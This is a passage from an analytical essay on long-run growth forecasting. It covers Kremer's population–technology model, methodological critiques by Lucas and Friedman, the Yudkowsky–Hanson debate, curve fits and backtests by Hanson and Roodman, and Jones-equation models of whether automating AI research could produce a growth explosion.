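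| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 | Density in Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 | not calculated |

By 1500, the regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars. Australians lived by hunting and gathering but had boomerangs and spear-throwers. Tasmanians had neither, and they had lost the ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that if technology had nothing to do with initial population, the chance of this exact ranking would be 1 in 120.

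That figure compares his model only with chance. A larger landmass may also contain more plants and animals worth domesticating, which would produce the same ranking for another reason, and five regions are too few to separate the two explanations. The model also fits the regions' population densities less well than their ranking. Kremer set one number so that the model would match the Old World, and the model then gave the Americas less than a sixth of their actual density. That number was also about six times the estimate from his worldwide data. He shows that assuming a higher starting population and treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region would remove much of the gap for the Americas, but he chose those changes after seeing the misfit. The islands are decent evidence that population affects technology, but they are little help in estimating how strongly.

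Even so, no one could have tested the hyperbola this way, because it describes the world's total and makes no specific prediction about Tasmania.

### What broke the curve

Kremer's simplest equation also reaches infinity. It treats population as adjusting at once to better technology, but people can only have children so fast. In the full version of his model, population growth depends on income. It is negative when people are very poor, rises as they get richer, and falls again at high incomes, partly because parents with higher wages give up more income when they spend time on children.

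The break follows from this in steps. A growing population improves technology faster and faster. Eventually technology improves faster than the population can grow, so incomes rise. Once incomes pass the level at which population growth is highest, families shrink and population growth slows, without any famine or war.

Kremer's model explained the break in population growth but did not forecast it. He published about 25 years after the growth rate peaked, and he took the fall in births at high incomes from existing studies instead of deriving it. His model also gives no date for the turn. It did imply that population growth would keep falling as incomes rose. Growth fell from about 1.8 percent a year in the 1980s to 0.83 percent in 2026, and the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) reports that births per woman fell from 3.31 in 1990 to 2.25. That is close to the family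 size that von Foerster and colleagues thought would require extraordinary measures.

The model also shows what happens to technology once population stops responding to it. Kremer estimates that, with population held fixed, technology's own growth exponent would be about 0.4, so its percentage growth rate would keep falling. The combined exponent was about 4 while better technology led to more people and more people led to more ideas. If population instead grows at a steady 1 percent a year, whatever technology does, technology grows at a steady 2 percent. The same equations therefore produce an explosion, steady growth or a slowdown, depending on what determines the number of researchers. In models of AI research, machines take the place of the extra people, which would in effect restore the feedback from technology to the number of researchers.

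### Measurement, theory and prediction

Economists argued over this distinction long before anyone applied it to AI. In 1947 Tjalling Koopmans published *Measurement Without Theory*, a review of Arthur Burns and Wesley Mitchell's study of business cycles, which had measured the timing and size of the ups and downs in hundreds of economic series. Koopmans objected that Burns and Mitchell hadn't explained the behaviour that produced those movements, so a government couldn't use their results to predict what would happen if it changed its policy.

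He compared their work to that of Kepler, who found the shape of the planets' orbits from observations before Newton explained it. Kepler's laws, which are fitted curves, predict the planets' positions very well. But they can't be used to work out what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun lost half its mass, because they don't include the Sun's mass.

Robert Lucas gave the objection its best-known form in 1976, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique*. Suppose prices have long risen by about 2 percent a year, and workers agree their wages on that basis. In a year when prices unexpectedly rise by 5 percent, wages lag behind, so employers earn more and hire more people. After enough such years, higher inflation goes with lower unemployment in the statistics, a relationship called the Phillips curve. If a government sees this and decides to hold inflation at 5 percent for good,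 workers soon expect 5 percent and ask for raises to match, and the extra jobs disappear. The relationship was real, but it held only while people expected the old policy. Something similar happened in the United States in the 1970s, when inflation and unemployment were both high.

Lucas wanted economists to model what stays the same when policy changes, such as people's preferences and the available technology. Such models are said to have microfoundations. His critique is a reason to distrust a trend once its causes change, but it doesn't show which way the trend will bend. It applies to both smooth and accelerating trends, and to parts of mechanistic models. For example, Kremer's link between income and births is an observed pattern that a change in customs or family policy could shift. Since a model may explain one thing and merely fit another, a reader needs to know whether it explains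 the cause that is about to change.

By contrast, Milton Friedman argued in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953) that economists should judge a theory by whether its predictions come true, not by whether its assumptions are realistic. His example was an expert billiard player, whose shots we can predict well by assuming that he calculates the angles with perfect mathematics, although he doesn't. Kremer's simple model assumes that population adjusts instantly, which is impossible. By Friedman's standard this is a minor fault, because the assumption does little harm to the model's predictions over most of history.

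Friedman's standard is useful protection against elaborate mechanisms that predict nothing, but it can reveal a model's failure too late. In 1990 the hyperbola's thirty-year-old forecast was only about 6 percent below the actual population. Thirty years later the formula was off by more than a factor of three. Applying the standard to all the formula's predictions would probably have given earlier warning, because the formula also predicted a rising growth rate, and that prediction had been wrong since about 1970. But such a warning comes only after the causes have begun to change, and forecasts of takeoff are about a change that mostly lies ahead.

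### Yudkowsky and Hanson on the limits of past trends

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued about this with Robin Hanson for years. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) describes the disagreement as one between the Lucas critique and the "outside view", which means forecasting from the record of similar cases while ignoring the details of the new one. Psychologists have found, for example, that people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately from last year's date than from imagining each step.

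Yudkowsky begins with a conversation with the futurist Ray Kurzweil in about 2001. Kurzweil had a chart in which Moore's law continued at its historical pace until a $1,000 computer was a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Yudkowsky asked why the pace would stay the same once minds that powerful existed. Kurzweil answered, off the cuff, that such machines would keep the trend going. He took the trend as given and used the machines to explain how it would continue.

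Yudkowsky thinks this gets the causes backwards. Chips improve because engineers work on them, so faster engineers should improve them faster. He imagines minds that run a million times as fast as a human brain. If they still took eighteen months to design the next generation of chips, they would be working on it for 1.5 million years of their own time. He doesn't trust simple calculations like Solomonoff's, in which computer speed becomes infinite after three years, and claims only that progress would be much faster than the old trend.

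One objection is that chips get harder to improve. Yudkowsky replies that if the difficulty rose steeply enough to prevent acceleration, it should already have slowed human engineers to less than exponential progress, unless it happened to jump just as AI took over. He gives too little attention to the extra researchers chipmakers needed to keep Moore's law going, but the historical figures still support his conclusion. The research needed for each doubling rose eighteen-fold while the number of transistors on a chip rose roughly three-million-fold. At that rate, when chips become ten times better, the next doubling becomes about 1.6 times as hard. Researchers who ran on those chips and thought ten times as fast would more than make up for that. This assumes that only thinking speed limits them, but building factories or running experiments might also hold them back.

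Hanson distrusts this kind of reasoning altogether. His 2008 post *Outside View of Singularity*, which Yudkowsky quotes at length, lists four past events that moved growth to a faster rate with little warning: the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He concludes from their timing that another is perhaps overdue. He expects the transition to take a few years at most, after which the economy would double every week to every month. Hanson therefore accepts that growth could rise far above 2 percent, but he disagrees with Yudkowsky about what can support such a forecast.

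Hanson's second post from the same year, *Test Near, Apply Far*, argues more generally that because inventing new theories and concepts is "way too easy", people should first show that a concept works on familiar problems with plenty of data, and only then apply it to the distant future. Yudkowsky's argument relies on quantities such as the difficulty of an improvement and the problem-solving power of a mind, and there is no agreed way to measure either.

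Yudkowsky replies that the outside view gives whatever result its user likes, because everyone picks a different set of similar cases. Kurzweil picks Moore's law, Hanson picks farming and industry, and another writer picked "beliefs in coming of a new world", which have never yet come true. Last year's shopping is a good guide to this year's because the two are so alike. Yudkowsky sees no reason to expect past cases to be as good a guide when the new case differs from them more than they differ from one another. He also thinks that nobody can know enough to give a doubling time as precise as Hanson's.

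Hanson has also built a mechanistic model, in which engineers copy human brains into software and a company that wants more skilled workers buys more computers. Yudkowsky objected that the model covers only the number of minds and leaves out minds that are faster, larger or better designed, so its growth forecast must be too low. Hanson replied that leaving something out of a model doesn't mean he thinks it negligible, and that every model has to leave out important things. Yudkowsky accepted this but pointed out that everything left out here would push growth up.

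Yudkowsky has the better argument about whether to extend a trend after its causes have changed. Kurzweil's chart fails the simplest version of the test, because its forecast would stay the same if every engineer were replaced with something a million times faster. But Yudkowsky's own account only partly passes. When the cause changes, it predicts a direction, "way up", but no amount. He admits that he lacked the data for more and that complicated models are hard to fit to limited evidence. Hanson's demand to test a concept first where data are plentiful is fair, and Kremer's work shows that a causal model can meet it. Kremer's main cause was population, for which estimates already existed. He tested it on the growth of world population and by comparing regions that the sea had cut off from one another.

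### From full mechanism to pure curve

Most models fall between these examples. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* collects many of them, and they differ greatly in how much of each one a reader can change.

A version of Ray Solomonoff's model is near the mechanistic end. In it, the AI research community grows with the money people spend on computers. Sandberg calculates how long the model takes to reach infinity after machines reach roughly human ability. It takes under five years if each year's spending would buy, at the starting price, as much research capacity as all the human researchers provide. With a tenth of that money it takes about eleven years, and with a hundredth about twenty-one. A reader who doubts the spending figure can substitute another and see how much the forecast changes.

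Rein Taagepera's 1979 model links population, technology and natural resources. Growth is hyperbolic at first, and later growth depends on which limit takes effect first. If resources run out, population levels off and probably declines. If recycling improves in time, hyperbolic growth continues for longer, and a very large population with resources to spare grows double-exponentially, without a singularity. A simple hyperbola fitted to the early growth would match it just as well but would not indicate these later outcomes.

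Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is only partly a causal explanation. In his equations, knowledge and technology drive each other, but he assumes that the supply of computing grows exponentially without explaining why. The model predicts double-exponential growth with no singularity. Sandberg asks why the supply of computing wouldn't grow faster as knowledge increases. If it did, even slightly, the model would reach infinity at a finite date, so its main forecast depends on the unexplained assumption.

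Models of smooth growth can have the same fault. Sandberg describes how the economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen ruled out any model in which knowledge becomes infinite at a finite future date or starts from zero at a finite past date. Only a growth exponent of exactly 1 meets both conditions, so they concluded that knowledge grows exponentially. Sandberg objects that a model doesn't need to hold for all time.

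Formulas at the other end of the range include no cause. Gerald Hawkins fitted an equation to the dates of five "mindsteps", his name for fundamental changes in human thought, and found that further ones would come faster and faster until 2053. Many other equations would have fitted as well, because there were so few points and Hawkins himself decided what counted as a mindstep. Sandberg warns that people remember recent events better, and that those who already expect a singularity are more likely to try formulas that contain one.

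Theodore Modis listed turning points in the history of the universe and fitted an S-shaped curve to them. The curve put the present about halfway along, with change slowing from here on. Kurzweil plotted the same data differently and concluded that the rate of fundamental change was doubling every decade.

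## Testing a fitted curve before extending it

Theodore Modis and Ray Kurzweil could draw opposite conclusions from the same turning points because more than one curve usually fits a list of past dates. A forecaster can narrow the choice with four tests: comparing the curve with rival curves, fitting it to old data and checking how well it predicts what came next (a backtest), stating how random events push the world off the curve, and finding out where the data came from. World output over thousands of years is a good subject for all four tests because researchers have fitted very different curves to it.

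### Rival curves

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted several curves to 54 estimates of world output that start two million years ago. In his revision of May 2000, one curve is a hyperbola, like von Foerster's for population. Another is a sum of four exponentials, each with its own constant growth rate. The slowest dominates at first, and the faster ones, which start tiny, overtake it in turn. Their sum missed the data by 1.8 percent on average, while the hyperbola missed by 10 percent and reached infinity in 2004.

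The exponentials had an advantage because they have eight adjustable numbers (a level and a growth rate for each exponential), while a hyperbola has at most three. The Bayesian information criterion, a standard way to correct for this, adds a penalty of about 4 points per extra number with 54 data points, or 20 points for five. The exponentials' closer fit improves their score by about 185 points on the same scale, if the errors are independent. They aren't, because output drifts around Hanson's curve in waves of 500 to 1,500 years, but the exponentials would probably still score better.

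He needed all four, since three gave a visibly much worse fit. But one of the four, with a doubling time of 58 years, matched no obvious period of history and seemed to be there only to smooth the change from farming to industry. Hanson therefore preferred a model with three exponentials and an adjustable speed of transition. It combines the output of an old mode of growth, $x$, with that of a new one, $y$:

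$$C = (x^a + y^a)^{1/a}$$

When $a$ is 1 this is a plain sum. A large $a$ makes the switch abrupt, and an $a$ near zero spreads it over a long time. The model also has eight adjustable numbers, and its average error was 1.7 percent. These are its modes, with the growth of animal brains as an earlier reference point:

| What grew | Doubling time | Became dominant | Speed-up over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
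| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 152 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 144 times |

An error of 1.7 percent is hardly better than one of 1.8 percent, so fit alone can't choose between Hanson's two models.

### Backtests

Hanson refitted both models to the data up to 1900 and used them to forecast growth over the next hundred years. The four exponentials predicted that world output would rise 35-fold, and it rose 37-fold. His preferred model had fitted the whole record slightly better, but its forecast was less accurate. It predicted a 22-fold rise, mainly because it dated the dominance of industry to around 2060 instead of 2020. The two forecasts amount to annual growth of 3.6 and 3.1 percent, compared with actual growth of 3.7 percent.

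The 35-fold forecast is impressive, but Hanson chose the number of exponentials after seeing the twentieth century. An economist in 1900 would have had no particular reason to use four. The years since he wrote are a fairer test. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, according to *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020). Hanson's published numbers imply growth by a factor of about 2.4 under the four-exponential model and 2.7 under his preferred model, so both models overestimated growth.

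Hanson's most famous forecast comes from the preferred model and assumes that the next mode would speed up growth by about as much as earlier ones did. Dividing the industrial mode's doubling time of 6.3 years by the three factors in the table gives doubling times of 2.1, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks for the next mode. Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate."

The estimate looks precise only because three factors happen to be close together. One compares hunting with the growth of animal brains, which Hanson admits is not obviously growth in output. Another uses a doubling time of 6.3 years for industry, although world output was taking about 15 years to double when he wrote. If the factors are random draws from a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the usual formula for predicting one more draw gives a 95 percent range of three and a half days to seven weeks.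 With only the two transitions within world output, the range runs from growth slightly slower than industry's to growth 39,000 times faster.

The four-exponential model, which did better in the backtest, gives possible doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years. The date of the next transition is no more certain, since Hanson's preferred model put it in 1976, 1996, 2067, 2072, 2075 or 2120, depending on what he assumed would stay the same from one mode to the next.

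In the December 2000 version of the paper, Hanson gives the next doubling time in days, instead of the weeks in the May abstract, and says that the evidence only "weakly suggests" such a mode. He also made the conclusion more cautious. In May he wrote that the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century. In the later text, which Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* quotes, he wrote "could see" and gave a doubling time of "roughly two weeks or less".

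Hanson also looked for evidence that he hadn't used in the fit. In *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias, he points out that his model has growth speeding up smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until farming was well established, which conflicts with the idea of a revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago. He cites new finds, including stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than archaeologists had expected, as signs of gradual change. These finds count against a sudden revolution, but they don't favour his model over its main rival, a hyperbola, which also predicts gradual change.

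### The random process around the curve

A fitted curve can be tested against data only if the modeler states what kind of noise to expect. Otherwise, the modeler can dismiss any gap between the curve and the data as noise.

Suppose an epidemic kills a tenth of the world's people. The survivors will together have fewer children and fewer ideas, so the loss carries forward and delays later growth. A forecaster who treats deviations as noise around a fixed curve would instead predict that output returns to the curve by the next data point.

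Roodman built a model in which shocks carry forward, using mathematics that financial economists developed for share prices. Its core is

$$\text{growth rate of output} = s\,y^{B}$$

where $y$ is world output and $s$ sets the pace. $B$ equals the growth exponent $r$ minus 1, so growth is superexponential when $B$ is above 0. The full model adds a term for steady gains or losses, such as the wearing out of machinery, and a random shock at every instant.

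Roodman modelled the shocks explicitly for several reasons. The gaps between his data points range from 5,000 years at the start to nine years at the end, and a model of this type can estimate how much random drift to expect over each. It also gives a margin of error, which most earlier fits to very long-run data lacked. From data since 10,000 BC, he estimates $B$ at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. If the model is right, this estimate rules out exponential growth.

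He also hoped that randomness would make an infinite economy possible but not inevitable. In 20 simulated histories that began in 10,000 BC, one economy exploded by 3000 BC and others still had not by AD 5000. Starting from actual output in 2019, however, the chance in the model that output never explodes is about 1 in $10^{69}$. The median explosion date is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either side. These odds assume that the equation is correct at all levels of output.

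The model also failed a backtest, which Roodman describes in a plain-language account for the funder Open Philanthropy. For each of 14 dates, he fitted the model only to earlier data, simulated many paths forward, and checked where actual output fell among them. If the model were right, the 14 results would be spread evenly between the 0th and 100th percentiles. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and output at the next two dates, 1870 and 1913, was also above the 90th. Three results in a row that high would occur by chance about 1 percent of the time. At all four dates since 1990, output was low relative to the simulations. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past and that his model isn't flexible enough to fit an event as large and sudden as the Industrial Revolution.

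The low values since 1990 matter most for the forecast. Roodman also draws a simple hyperbola through the data, and this curve reaches infinity in 2047. On that curve, output should have been growing by roughly 6.5 percent a year in 2019, but actual growth since 2000 had averaged about 3.7 percent. Output was close to the curve, but its growth rate was far below the curve's. Von Foerster's population formula began to fail in the same way. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* likewise finds that growth over the last half-century has fallen well behind the long-run pattern.

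### The data

Nobody measured the world's population or economic output in 5000 BC. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) compares six sets of long-run population estimates and describes the method behind them all as educated guesswork. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones wrote of their early figures that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often," and their estimates are among the most widely used.

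The output figures depend on the same population guesses. Roodman's series begins with 4 million people multiplied by 400 dollars each, a standard estimate of bare subsistence. Until about 1800 most people lived near that level, so the output data are mostly population estimates multiplied by a nearly constant number. If a curve fits both population and output, the second fit therefore adds little evidence.

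In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel asks how well anyone can estimate growth rates that far back. He compares the hyperbola with a step up in the growth rate in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. Both have slow growth early and fast growth late, but only in the hyperbola was growth already accelerating in the thousands of years before industrialization, the period with the worst data. When Garfinkel fitted an equation like Roodman's to population estimates up to 1700, the range for $B$ ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes zero, which means plain exponential growth, and values not far below Roodman's 0.55. The pre-industrial data therefore barely support a long hyperbolic trend, but they don't rule one out.

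One simple argument for continuous acceleration depends heavily on a guess about how many people were alive in Roman times. A defender of that view calculated that if population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same growth rate would have produced a rise of about 13,000-fold over the previous 10,000 years. No plausible estimate is that high, so the defender concluded that growth must have sped up well before industrialization. But if the figure for AD 1 is too low, and population only doubled over the next 1,500 years, the same calculation gives a hundredfold rise over the earlier period, which is believable.

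Roodman replied that Garfinkel was mostly arguing against a $B$ of exactly 1, the value von Foerster and Kremer found for population, whereas any value above zero still leads to a singularity. He also objected that people in this debate compare curves without stating a random process, so nobody can say what evidence would count against a curve. He accepted that growth may well accelerate in episodes, and that with data this bad, elaborate mathematics might reveal no more than a verbal argument.

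Garfinkel doubted more broadly whether one equation with fixed parameters could describe ten thousand years of history. Farming societies got their energy from plants and muscle and did almost no organised research, and most of their people had no education. He thought the right conclusion might be that we know very little about why growth changed.

Roodman's point about $B$ doesn't resolve the problem with the evidence from before 1700, because Garfinkel's range includes zero and negative values. Garfinkel's step also has a weakness, because economic historians disagree about why so many conditions changed within the same few centuries. Roodman's backtest somewhat favours Garfinkel, because if growth had followed a smooth hyperbola, the model should not have mispredicted the nineteenth century three times in a row.

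### Exponential growth is a fitted curve too

People who reject hyperbolas usually fall back on steady exponential growth, which needs the same tests. *Is Growth Additive?* (Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) compares exponential with straight-line growth in total factor productivity, a measure of how much output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. In its additive model, productivity rises by the same amount each year instead of the same percentage, which corresponds to a growth exponent of 0.

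One paper fitted two models to US productivity data for 1947 to 1983 and used them to forecast the years to 2019. In the additive model, productivity rises by a constant amount each year, and in the exponential model it rises by a constant percentage. With productivity set at 1 in 1947, the additive model's line rises by about 0.025 a year, reaching 1.9 in 1983 and 2.8 in 2019. An exponential curve that also rose from 1 to 1.9 by 1983 would reach 3.6 in 2019. Actual productivity stayed near the line. Economists have long puzzled over a slowdown in productivity growth, but the additive model predicts a falling growth rate, because a yearly gain of 0.025 is 2.5 percent of the 1947 level and only 1.25 percent of the 1987 level, which is twice as high.

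Jones and colleagues also expressed each model as a random process with a trend that could drift over time, and scored the models' ten-year forecasts on more than a century of US data. They initially gave the exponential model a 90 percent weight, but by 2022 almost all the weight had moved to the additive model. The additive model's typical ten-year error for the US was about a third smaller than the exponential model's. In a separate comparison, it had smaller errors in 22 of 23 countries.

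It can take a long time to tell the two curves apart. If productivity grows by 2 percent a year with 1 percent noise, about ten years of data are enough, but only if nothing else changes. Robert Solow, who pioneered this way of measuring productivity, had data for 1909 to 1949. Jones and colleagues find that they can't tell the curves apart using his data, because the trend changed around 1930.

That change also limits what we can conclude from the additive model. The amount added to US productivity each year roughly tripled between the 1920s and 1950, and neither model predicted this. Philippon's earlier work finds straight-line growth at the technological frontier from 1650 to 1830, from 1830 to 1930, and from 1930 until today. Over a long period, a series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, looks like acceleration. The three economists claim only that the line is a useful approximation,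 and they can't rule out a curve that bends slightly upwards.

Their result is about productivity, not income. A more productive economy also builds up more capital, so output per hour still curves upwards in the additive model, though less than the exponential model predicts. Theory doesn't require exponential growth either. *Rethinking the Concept of Long-Run Economic Growth* argues that economists need a broader idea of regular growth, and illustrates this with a standard growth model in which population stops growing.

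### How far to extend a curve that passes

A curve that passed all four tests would justify a forecast about as far ahead as its successful backtests reached, with errors of about the same size. For the additive model, that means ten or fifteen years of productivity growth. The forecaster should still allow for a break in the trend. Philippon's periods include two breaks since 1650, around 1830 and 1930, which implies about a 5 percent chance of one per decade. That rate doesn't indicate what would cause the next break or how large it would be.

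Extending a curve beyond the data it was tested on requires some reason to think that the causes of growth will stay the same. Nearly all the growth that Roodman's curve predicts before 2047 happens at levels of output that no economy has reached, so no backtest can cover it. Extending a trend in AI time horizons to tasks much longer than any METR has measured has the same problem.

Roodman takes the fit as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that it could grow enormously or collapse. He doesn't treat 2047 as a literal forecast. Cold Takes adds that replacing the hyperbola with a sequence of growth modes would still leave a good chance of explosive growth this century, although there is no strong reason for the modes to follow a regular pattern. Both readings give good reason not to treat steady growth as certain. But the starting odds already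 include the accelerations that these curves describe, so the curves add little new evidence for takeoff.

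## Writing out the feedback loop and finding its threshold

The curves fitted to past output describe economies in which people did all the research. Anyone who expects AI to change that needs a model of how research works, but people usually first make the argument in words. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, quote a typical version: once AI models can automate AI research, "that's enough" to start intense feedback loops, and millions of automated researchers could then compress a decade of further progress into a shorter period.

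To check the argument, we have to write down what research progress depends on, because we need to compare how fast AI's help grows with how fast the next improvement gets harder to find.

### The Jones equation

Several recent models of AI research start from an equation in a 1995 paper by Charles Jones. In the notation Ord uses, it is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology, $L$ is the amount of research labour, and $\delta$ is the productivity of each researcher.

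The exponent $\lambda$ allows for duplicated effort. If it were 1, twice as many researchers would make twice as much progress in a year. At 0.6 they make only about 52 percent more, because some of them work on the same idea or spend their time coordinating.

The term $\beta$ represents ideas getting harder to find. Dividing both sides by $A$ shows what it does to the percentage growth rate:

$$\text{growth rate of } A = \frac{\delta L^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

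If $\beta$ is 0.5, a fourfold improvement in technology halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve. A fixed number of researchers therefore can't sustain even exponential growth. For growth to stay steady, $L^{\lambda}$ must rise as fast as $A^{\beta}$, so technology doubles $\lambda/\beta$ times each time research effort doubles. The ratio $\lambda/\beta$ is called the returns to research. For Moore's law, the eighteen-fold rise in research effort and the three-million-fold rise in transistors per chip give returns of about 5.

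In both Jones's and Kremer's accounts, the extra researchers came from a population that grew as technology improved. Models of AI research need a different source of labour.

### Replacing researchers with AI

Suppose AI systems do all the research. The amount of labour is then the computing power they run on, $C$, multiplied by their efficiency, which is the amount of research they do with each unit of computing power. If a better algorithm halves the computing power that each AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many of them. Efficiency is also the technology that they are improving, so it is $A$, and

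$$L = CA$$

Putting this into the Jones equation gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta (CA)^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

If computing power is fixed, $\delta C^{\lambda}$ is a constant. The result is the growth equation $dA/dt = kA^r$, with

$$r = 1 + \lambda - \beta$$

Growth is superexponential when $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, meaning that extra AI labour speeds up research by more than the rising difficulty slows it down. The table shows two cases that differ only in $\beta$. In both, AI efficiency is tripling every year at the start.

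| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.6, β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of ten times the labour on research speed | 3.98 times faster | 3.98 times faster |
| Effect of ten times the efficiency on difficulty | 3.16 times harder | 5.01 times harder |
| Growth rate after a tenfold improvement | 1.26 times the old rate | 0.79 times the old rate |
| Growth exponent, r | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Returns to research, λ/β | 1.2 | 0.86 |
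| Time to a thousandfold improvement | 4.5 years | 9.1 years |
| Time to a millionfold improvement | 6.8 years | 27 years |

The verbal argument fits both columns equally well. In both, AI systems do all the research and every improvement adds to the number of AI researchers, but growth accelerates in one column and slows in the other. A model that sets $\beta$ to 0.5 therefore needs evidence precise enough to rule out 0.7.

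Ord points out that this is a model of a labour explosion, and not of an intelligence explosion, because the AI systems become more numerous without becoming more intelligent. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since they could also work on making themselves more intelligent when that was the better option. (He also questions the power-law form of the equation, which matters for what happens above the threshold.)

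The substitution $L = CA$ also requires $A to measure how efficiently AI systems run. Cunningham and colleagues instead define algorithmic efficiency by training, as the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability. By one such measure, the time needed to match the training performance of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Using less computing power to train a model doesn't automatically reduce the computing power needed to run it, so a modeller who sets $A$ from data on training efficiency has to justify that choice.

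### Two quantities called r

The growth exponent, $1 + \lambda - \beta$, is above 1 exactly when the returns to research, $\lambda/\beta$, are above 1. Ord uses the letter $r$ for the exponent, while Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use it for the returns to software research.

The returns to research and the growth exponent differ when they are not 1, and confusing them can badly distort a forecast. If $\lambda$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.3, the returns to research are 2 but the growth exponent is 1.3. For a technology that is initially tripling every year, the correct exponent gives a singularity in about three years, while mistakenly using 2 in the growth equation gives one in eleven months.

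The returns to research also aren't enough on their own to date the singularity. If $\lambda$ were 0.3 and $\beta$ were 0.15, the returns would still be 2, but the exponent would be 1.15 and the singularity would be six years away.

Researchers often estimate the returns because they can do so from historical growth rates, without knowing $\lambda$ or $\beta$ separately. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the usual reasoning. If algorithms have improved faster than the research inputs behind them have grown, the returns exceed 1, and the loop should explode once better algorithms supply the research labour. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* applies this test to AI software, using the number of human researchers as a proxy for research effort. It finds that software has probably improved faster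 than effort has grown, and concludes that software progress could accelerate even if the amount of computer hardware stayed constant.

The test assumes that technology has been growing at a steady rate. If progress was slowing during the period measured, dividing the growth of technology by the growth of effort will overestimate the returns, because technology is still growing faster than the current growth in effort can sustain. The result also depends on what counts as effort. AI research uses computing power for experiments, and if that has grown faster than the number of researchers, counting only people will make the returns look too high.

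### Adding up the loops

In the calculation so far, efficiency affects research only by adding AI labour and by making the next idea harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues describe a method for models with more connections. They draw each quantity as a point, with an arrow to it from each of its inputs, and give every arrow an elasticity.

The variables in the baseline model are algorithmic efficiency, AI capability, and the pace of algorithmic improvement, which is how much efficiency rises each year ($dA/dt$). Suppose a 1 percent rise in efficiency makes AI systems 2 percent more capable, and each 1 percent rise in capability raises the pace of improvement by 0.3 percent. Through this loop, the 1 percent rise in efficiency raises the pace of improvement by 2 × 0.3, or 0.6 percent, which is why the elasticities along a loop multiply.

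Efficiency also affects the pace directly, apart from what more capable AI contributes. Past discoveries may provide tools for new ones, or they may have used up the easy ideas. If this direct elasticity is 0.3, the two effects add up to 0.9. As a formula,

$$s + ab > 1$$

is the condition for acceleration, where $s$ is the direct elasticity, $a$ is the elasticity of capability with respect to efficiency, and $b$ is the elasticity of the pace with respect to capability. As with the growth exponent, a total of 0.9 means that the percentage growth rate falls. If $b$ were 0.4 instead of 0.3, the total would be 1.1 and growth would accelerate.

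The growth exponent derived above is the special case in which capability means the amount of AI labour. In that case, $a$ is 1, $b$ is $\lambda$ and $s$ is $1 - \beta$, so the total is $1 + \lambda - \beta$.

The choice of units for capability doesn't affect the result. On a different scale, a 1 percent rise in efficiency might count as a 4 percent rise in capability, but each percent of capability would then do half as much for research, and the product would still be 0.6. So the lack of an agreed unit for capability doesn't prevent us from asking whether *efficiency* will accelerate, but it is still an obstacle to claims about capability.

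A rearrangement of the condition shows what partial automation does to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and experiments into one quantity, research effort, and obtain

$$\text{returns to research} \times h \times a > 1$$

where $h$ is the percentage rise in research effort from a 1 percent rise in AI capability. If AI supplies all the labour, and its amount rises in proportion to efficiency, then $h \times a$ is 1 and the returns need only exceed 1. If a 1 percent gain in efficiency adds only half a percent to total research effort, because people and experiments still account for much of it, the returns must exceed 2. A high estimate of the returns is therefore not enough to show that today's loop is above the threshold, and the rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues puts it below, though getting stronger.

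### Loops through revenue and compute

All these calculations keep computing power fixed. In practice, AI companies can use the revenue from more capable models to buy more of it. Cunningham and colleagues add this by letting capability raise output, which can mean one company's revenue or the whole economy's, and letting output pay for computing power and data. If purchases rise in proportion to output, the condition becomes

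$$\frac{ab}{1-s} + yc + \frac{aye}{1-s} > 1$$

where $s$, $a$ and $b$ are as before and:

- $y$ is the elasticity of output with respect to capability;
- $c$ is the elasticity of capability with respect to training compute and data together;
- $e$ is the elasticity of the pace of improvement with respect to the computing power used for research.

The term with $b$ is the baseline loop. The term $yc$ represents companies selling better AI and spending the revenue on larger training runs, which works even if algorithms never improve. In the remaining term, the revenue pays for computing power for research, which leads to better algorithms.

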